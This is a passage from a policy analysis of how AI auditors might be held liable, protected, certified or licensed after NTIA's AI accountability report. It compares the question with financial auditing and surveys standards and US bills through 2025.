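Liability gives an auditor a reason to be careful even when the client would prefer leniency. ForHumanity wanted auditors to be liable for "false assurance of compliance", meaning a statement that a system complies when it does not. It also wanted audits to stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions, which would make wrong answers easier to prove. If an auditor reports that a hiring tool selects women at 84% of the rate for men and the correct figure is 70%, a court can identify the error. It is much harder to prove that an auditor was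 wrong to call a company's risk management "adequate". However, auditors who fear lawsuits may avoid important questions that need judgment.

The Future Society, an AI-governance nonprofit, opposed holding auditors absolutely liable because that would assume they can detect novel risks. It wanted developers, deployers and auditors to share liability so that each has a reason to be careful. It also warned of "liability-washing", in which a company commissions an audit to evade responsibility. The law firm DLA Piper described a similar effect favorably, writing that accountability measures can reduce a company's potential liability by showing diligence. Both descriptions are plausible. A careful audit is fair evidence that a company took precautions, but if a favorable report automatically protected the company, the company would have an incentive to look for a lenient auditor.

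If an auditor and the maker of an AI tool share liability, the law must still settle how much each can be made to pay. Suppose rejected applicants win $1 million and a court assigns 20% of the blame to the auditor. Under proportionate liability, the auditor owes $200,000, and the applicants lose the rest if the tool's maker is bankrupt. Under joint liability, they could collect the full $1 million from the auditor. That protects the applicants better, but it could leave small audit firms unable to get insurance. Since 1995, federal securities law has generally used proportionate liability for defendants who did not knowingly break the law.

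The rejected applicants might not be able to sue the auditor, because they didn't hire it. In a similar dispute over financial auditing in 1931, New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue an accounting firm for ordinary negligence over a balance sheet prepared for someone else, though it allowed a claim for fraud. Some states have since widened auditors' duties, and securities laws give investors separate rights. Goodman asked whether AI auditors should answer only to clients or also as "public fiduciaries", with duties to people who rely on their work. Without such a duty, liability would mainly protect the party that chose the auditor.

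### Protection for people who test AI

Researchers face a different legal risk. A researcher who submits invented applications to the hiring tool may violate its terms of use, and the company could threaten to sue before anyone learns the result. Some commenters wanted a safe harbor (legal protection for people who meet stated conditions) for researchers who evaluate AI in good faith, and perhaps for some auditors. Goodman also cited research by Deborah Raji and colleagues, who found that fear of lawsuits or corporate retaliation can weaken an audit.

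A narrow legal protection for testing would not conflict with ForHumanity's proposal, because auditors could still be liable for false reports. Protecting the companies that build or use AI is more controversial. Senator Dick Durbin opposed exempting them from liability for harm, and Global Partners Digital, a human rights organization, thought liability waivers were inappropriate. Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups, cited existing federal safe harbors with approval because they encourage compliance. Few commenters discussed safe harbors.

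The EU's Digital Services Act already gives some outside researchers a role separate from that of paid auditors. Approved researchers can obtain data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks, but they must be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. This role suits public-interest researchers better than a full audit contract because they can investigate one problem without certifying the whole system.

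### NTIA's answer and later law

NTIA treated finance as a model but did not propose an equivalent rule on auditor liability for AI. Goodman called AI liability largely beyond the report's scope and expected courts, agencies and legislatures to work it out. The third recommendation asks federal agencies to work with stakeholders on how existing liability rules apply and whether to supplement them. Auditor liability and safe harbors both appear as open questions, and Goodman wanted both affected communities and the people a safe harbor would protect to help examine any such proposal. This caution was reasonable for a general AI liability law, but NTIA could have recommended a narrower rule against knowingly or carelessly false audit reports, which would have raised fewer difficulties.

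The EU's AI Act generally requires the outside bodies that assess certain high-risk systems to carry liability insurance, but national law still largely determines when they owe compensation. The European Commission abandoned its separate AI liability proposal in 2025. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and make its manufacturer liable for defects that cause injury or property damage. They do not cover discrimination, so they would not help the rejected applicant.

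Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced a bill in September 2025 to apply product liability to AI systems. In 2024, researchers had asked for a copyright exemption that would let them bypass technical controls while testing generative AI for bias and other harms. The Librarian of Congress refused that October on the advice of the Copyright Office, which concluded that obstacles such as account suspensions came mainly from the platforms' control of their services. An effective safe harbor would therefore also have to limit how companies use their terms of service against researchers.

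## Who should accredit or license auditors

A careless auditor may never face a lawsuit, especially if rejected applicants have no right to sue. Several commenters therefore wanted someone to check auditors' competence before they start work and to remove those who work badly. They disagreed about who should do this.

### What commenters proposed

The American Institute of CPAs made the most demanding proposal, which would require AI auditors to hold professional licenses, follow ethical standards, and have outsiders check their work through peer review and inspection. The passage Goodman quotes does not specify who would issue the licenses. In accounting, state boards issue licenses and can revoke them.

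ForHumanity wanted auditors to be certified experts who follow a code of ethics, protect confidential information and accept liability for false assurance. It had already helped create one such credential, which trains auditors to look for risks to people with disabilities and would be useful for auditing a hiring tool. A private certifier can withdraw a bad auditor's certificate, but the auditor can keep selling audits unless customers or the law require one. ForHumanity also provides audit services, so someone else would have to decide whether its certificates deserve trust.

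The AI Policy and Governance Working Group wanted governments to explore conduct standards and certifications for auditors, and a way to settle disputes. It also suggested oversight boards modeled on the PCAOB, which would assess auditors' qualifications, oversee training materials and help resolve conflicts of interest. Auditors who examine the most powerful models might need special credentials, which would work partly as a security clearance, before they receive deeper access. The group noted that a researcher at a rival company could have both safety and commercial reasons for probing a competitor's system.

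The Center for Audit Quality (2023), which represents the firms that audit public companies, argued that a suitable profession already existed. Its members would gain work if policymakers agreed. These firms must be independent of their clients, keep up their training, follow ethics rules and maintain internal quality controls. The Center cited research suggesting that audit firms are more likely than engineering firms or consultancies to find errors in companies' sustainability reports. The research is relevant because much of a sustainability report has nothing to do with accounts, but checking one doesn't require testing software.

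Certification could instead apply only to audits of high-risk uses such as hiring. This would fit the outlook of the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, which emphasized companies' own accountability mechanisms. Its comment called them essential, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth (2023), the law firm that houses the think tank. A narrow rule would require fewer certified auditors, but someone would still have to decide which uses count as high-risk.

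### How financial auditors are approved and removed

Suppose the company that makes the hiring tool sells shares to the public. Its accounts then go through a system with several layers of approval:

1. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has recognized the accounting standards of the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) as authoritative since 1973. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the SEC may recognize a private board only if it meets certain conditions, including an ability to keep its standards current. The SEC can still write standards itself.
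2. The company's managers prepare the accounts under those standards and certify them.
3. The company hires an audit firm that has registered with the PCAOB. An unregistered firm may not do the audit.
4. The firm follows the PCAOB's auditing standards. The SEC must approve these standards, as well as the PCAOB's other rules and its budget.
5. The PCAOB inspects samples of the firm's work. It does so every year if the firm audits more than 100 public companies, and at least every three years if it audits fewer.
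6. If the PCAOB finds serious violations, it can fine the firm, bar individual accountants or revoke the firm's registration. The SEC can review these penalties or bring its own case.

In May 2024, the SEC permanently suspended the audit firm BF Borgers from practicing before it after finding systematic failures in audits and reviews used in more than 1,500 filings. The firm's clients had to find new auditors. Registration and inspection had not prevented the failures, but the SEC was able to end them by suspending the firm. No US body was responsible for suspending AI auditors in the same way.

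Goodman judged the financial system "relatively effective" but noted that it has critics. Some are in Congress, where the House passed a budget bill in May 2025 that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. The provision was dropped in the Senate.

### What an AI version would need

An AI version would need a counterpart for each of these steps. NIST or an international standards body could write criteria, and a federal agency could recognize them. As a counterpart to the managers' certified accounts, the Center for Audit Quality suggested borrowing another part of Sarbanes-Oxley, under which companies assess their financial controls every year and an outside auditor reports on the assessment. The hiring-tool company would state that it had followed AI safety standards during the year, and the auditor would check the statement. An oversight board would keep the register,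 employ inspectors and remove bad auditors.

The analogy fails at the first step because AI lacks settled standards. The Center told NTIA that its members' experience would let them "move quickly", but that an auditor without suitable criteria might be unable to perform an audit at all. Accountants could therefore move quickly only after somebody else had written the standards. EY's *Comment Letter*, from another of the largest accounting firms, also noted that AI had no generally accepted accountability mechanism and no disclosure regime to support one. An auditor of the hiring tool would therefore have no standard company statement to check.

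Inspection and licensing are also weaker without standards. PCAOB standards require specific procedures, so an inspector can show that a firm skipped one. If no standard requires AI auditors to compare results for disabled and non-disabled applicants, an inspector will find it hard to punish an auditor who didn't. A licensing board set up before standards exist could check diplomas and conflicts of interest, but it would struggle to judge the quality of an audit.

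AI systems are also more likely than a past year's accounts to change after an audit. The hiring-tool company could update its software a week later, which is why Resolution Economics, another commenter, wanted a new audit after every major update. AI systems also differ from one another more than balance sheets do. Someone who can test hiring software for bias may know nothing about self-driving cars, so a customer would learn little from a single "AI auditor" license. Goodman suggested building evaluations from a common core with extra modules for each sector. Credentials could work the same way, with a general qualification in audit methods and separate ones for employment, medicine or advanced models.

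AI auditors could adopt accountants' labels for different levels of assurance sooner than the rest of the accountants' system. The Center for Audit Quality explained that accountants distinguish an "examination", in which the auditor gives an opinion on whether the information meets the criteria, from a "review", which involves much less work and gives less assurance. They also use a consistent report format. If AI auditors had to label their work in a similar way, an employer could at least see whether a hiring tool had received a thorough audit or a quick one.

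### Too few auditors, and who might be shut out

Auditors were already in short supply in 2023. The International Association of Privacy Professionals described a "substantial gap" between the demand for experts in responsible AI and the number ready to do the work. GovAI acknowledged that the shortage was worst for the most advanced models.

Requiring a license could make this worse. Suppose 300 companies need an audit every year and each team can do ten, so 30 teams are needed. Forty teams have the skills, but only 25 have the required license, which leaves 50 companies without an auditor. If strict independence rules then exclude ten of those 25 teams, only 150 companies can get an audit. The government would have to postpone the audit requirement for the rest or relax its rules.

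An examination might also shut out some of the best auditors. GovAI's researchers Thornton, Schuett and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* that auditors of advanced models must try to provoke harmful behavior where no benchmark exists, sometimes without knowing in advance what behavior to look for. An examination can test whether a candidate knows how to apply the four-fifths rule, but it is a poor way to find someone who will discover a danger that nobody has described yet.

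Thornton and colleagues relied less on formal credentials. They proposed a secure system with tiers of access, in which only more trusted auditors could see a model's training data and design. They also proposed that several independent auditors examine the same company and that somebody compare their findings. Similarly, in France, two firms jointly audit a listed company's finances and highlight any disagreement. Comparing findings can expose a careless auditor even without a licensing board, but it requires at least twice as many auditors, and auditors are scarce.

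The harm a credential does depends on what it keeps uncredentialed people from doing. If the law requires a certified auditor for the hiring tool's official annual audit, an uncertified academic can still test the tool with invented applications and publish the results. The academic loses that role if companies or courts treat certified auditors as the only legitimate testers. Princeton CITP wanted several overlapping accountability mechanisms, which is a good reason to keep the official credential narrow, but the case for having one is still strong. Goodman cited research by Deborah Raji and colleagues, who studied auditing in fields such as pharmaceuticals and aviation. They concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" training, standardization and accreditation for outside AI auditors.

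### What NTIA recommended

In its section on auditor certification, NTIA's report says that auditors should be subject to "professional licensure, professional and ethical standards, and independent quality control and oversight". The quoted words come from the American Institute of CPAs, but only the footnote makes this clear, so it is easy to read the report as a call for licensed auditors. The report's formal recommendations do not repeat this wording.

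The first recommendation is milder and asks federal agencies to work with stakeholders on guidelines for AI audits and auditors. Goodman expected this work to "likely include" auditor certifications, audit methods and ways for regulators to recognize the appropriate ones. She thought the need to protect sensitive information and ensure that auditors are independent and expert might favor a certification process. The recommendation would not restrict audits to licensed people or create a new body like the PCAOB.

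Under certification with regulatory recognition, a private body could certify people to audit hiring software, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, could announce that it accepts audits by certificate holders. Auditors without the certificate could still sell their services, unlike auditors without a required license, but the agency would not accept their reports. The agency could also stop recognizing a certifier that approved bad auditors. This seems a better fit for an immature field than a license, because an agency can change a list of accepted certificates more easily than a legislature can rewrite a licensing law.

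The seventh recommendation would have the federal government help coordinate audit standards and auditor certifications so that they meet agencies' needs. It also proposes a national registry of AI audits that can be disclosed. A registry could help remove bad auditors even without licensing, since an agency that noticed several bad audits by one auditor could look up that auditor's other work.

In the *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* section of its 2024 report, NTIA wanted the government to build its own capacity to evaluate AI and to act as a "backstop" when private auditors fall short. It called the order of these steps an urgent question for policymakers but did not answer it.

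None of this removed the trade-off between the supply of auditors and the rigor of audits, which is partly why Goodman so strongly emphasized openness about methods. If the hiring tool's auditor publishes its tests, an academic can point out that none of them covered disability. But openness helps only if someone competent reads the report, and readers can't bar the auditor from doing another bad audit.

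Roll Call reported that Davidson thought a well-functioning audit system could take years and would need a "workforce of AI auditors" large enough to allow some independence.

### Federal policy since January 2025

NTIA had linked its first recommendation, that the government develop guidelines, to work on AI testing and evaluation that President Biden's Executive Order 14110 assigned to NIST. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before NIST had issued any certification standards for AI auditors. The revocation removed the presidential instruction behind much of the work, but it did not cancel NTIA's report, which was only advice, or NIST's general authority to work on standards.

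The accountants' association AICPA continued its efforts in March 2025 with a submission to the White House for its planned AI Action Plan (AICPA, 2025). The plan, published that July, supported research on evaluating AI and called for NIST guidance that agencies could use to evaluate their own systems. It included no proposal to certify or license outside auditors.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the main government contact for companies that want voluntary testing. NIST also began writing early "zero drafts" of AI standards, including one on testing and evaluation, for standards bodies to develop further. These drafts could eventually supply some of the criteria that auditors lack, but they do not establish who is qualified to apply them.

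### The international standard for certification bodies

The most concrete progress came from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025. The standard was still a draft when NTIA published its report. It sets requirements for bodies that certify companies under an earlier standard, ISO/IEC 42001.

The maker of the hiring tool would first set up policies and procedures for managing AI, as ISO/IEC 42001 requires. A certification body would then audit them and issue a certificate. An accreditation body, such as the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States, would check whether the certification body is competent, including whether its auditors know enough about AI. If the auditors do not, the accreditation body can suspend or withdraw the certification body's accreditation.

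This arrangement required no new federal agency, and it was operating before ISO/IEC 42006 was finished. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman, a certification body accredited by the ANSI board.

However, the certificate covers the company's management system, or how it organizes its work on AI. The hiring-tool company could have sound procedures and a valid certificate while its tool selects women at 70% of the rate for men. Accreditation is also generally voluntary in the United States. A certification body that loses it can keep selling certificates without the accreditation mark, and an employer may not notice that the mark is missing.

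### Bills to approve auditors

Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito introduced the VET AI Act in 2024 and again in 2025. It would direct NIST to write voluntary guidelines for internal and external AI assurance, and an advisory committee would recommend criteria for certifying the people and organizations that do this work. Of the federal proposals, this bill is the closest to NTIA's first recommendation. By contrast, the 2023 framework by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley would, as Roll Call described it, let a new agency conduct audits itself and license companies that develop high-risk AI. Under that plan, the maker of a hiring tool would be licensed, but its auditor would not.

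Two California bills from 2025 would have given the state a direct role. One of them, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to enroll with a state agency before conducting certain audits and let the public report misconduct by enrolled auditors. Enrollment is closer to a public register than to a license that tests competence. It would exclude fewer capable people, but employers would learn less from it about an auditor's competence.

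An early version of the second bill, SB 813, would have let the state attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models. Certification would have given developers a defense against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage, so they would have had a strong reason to seek it. The attorney general could have revoked an organization's designation if it failed to follow its own plan, lost its independence from the AI industry or relied on obsolete methods. These were clearer grounds for removal than most commenters had offered NTIA. But the legal defense would also have encouraged developers to look for lenient certifiers, and the attorney general would have needed enough technical staff to identify them.

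None of these bills had become law by the end of 2025. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, which added a legal risk for any state that wanted to approve AI auditors on its own.
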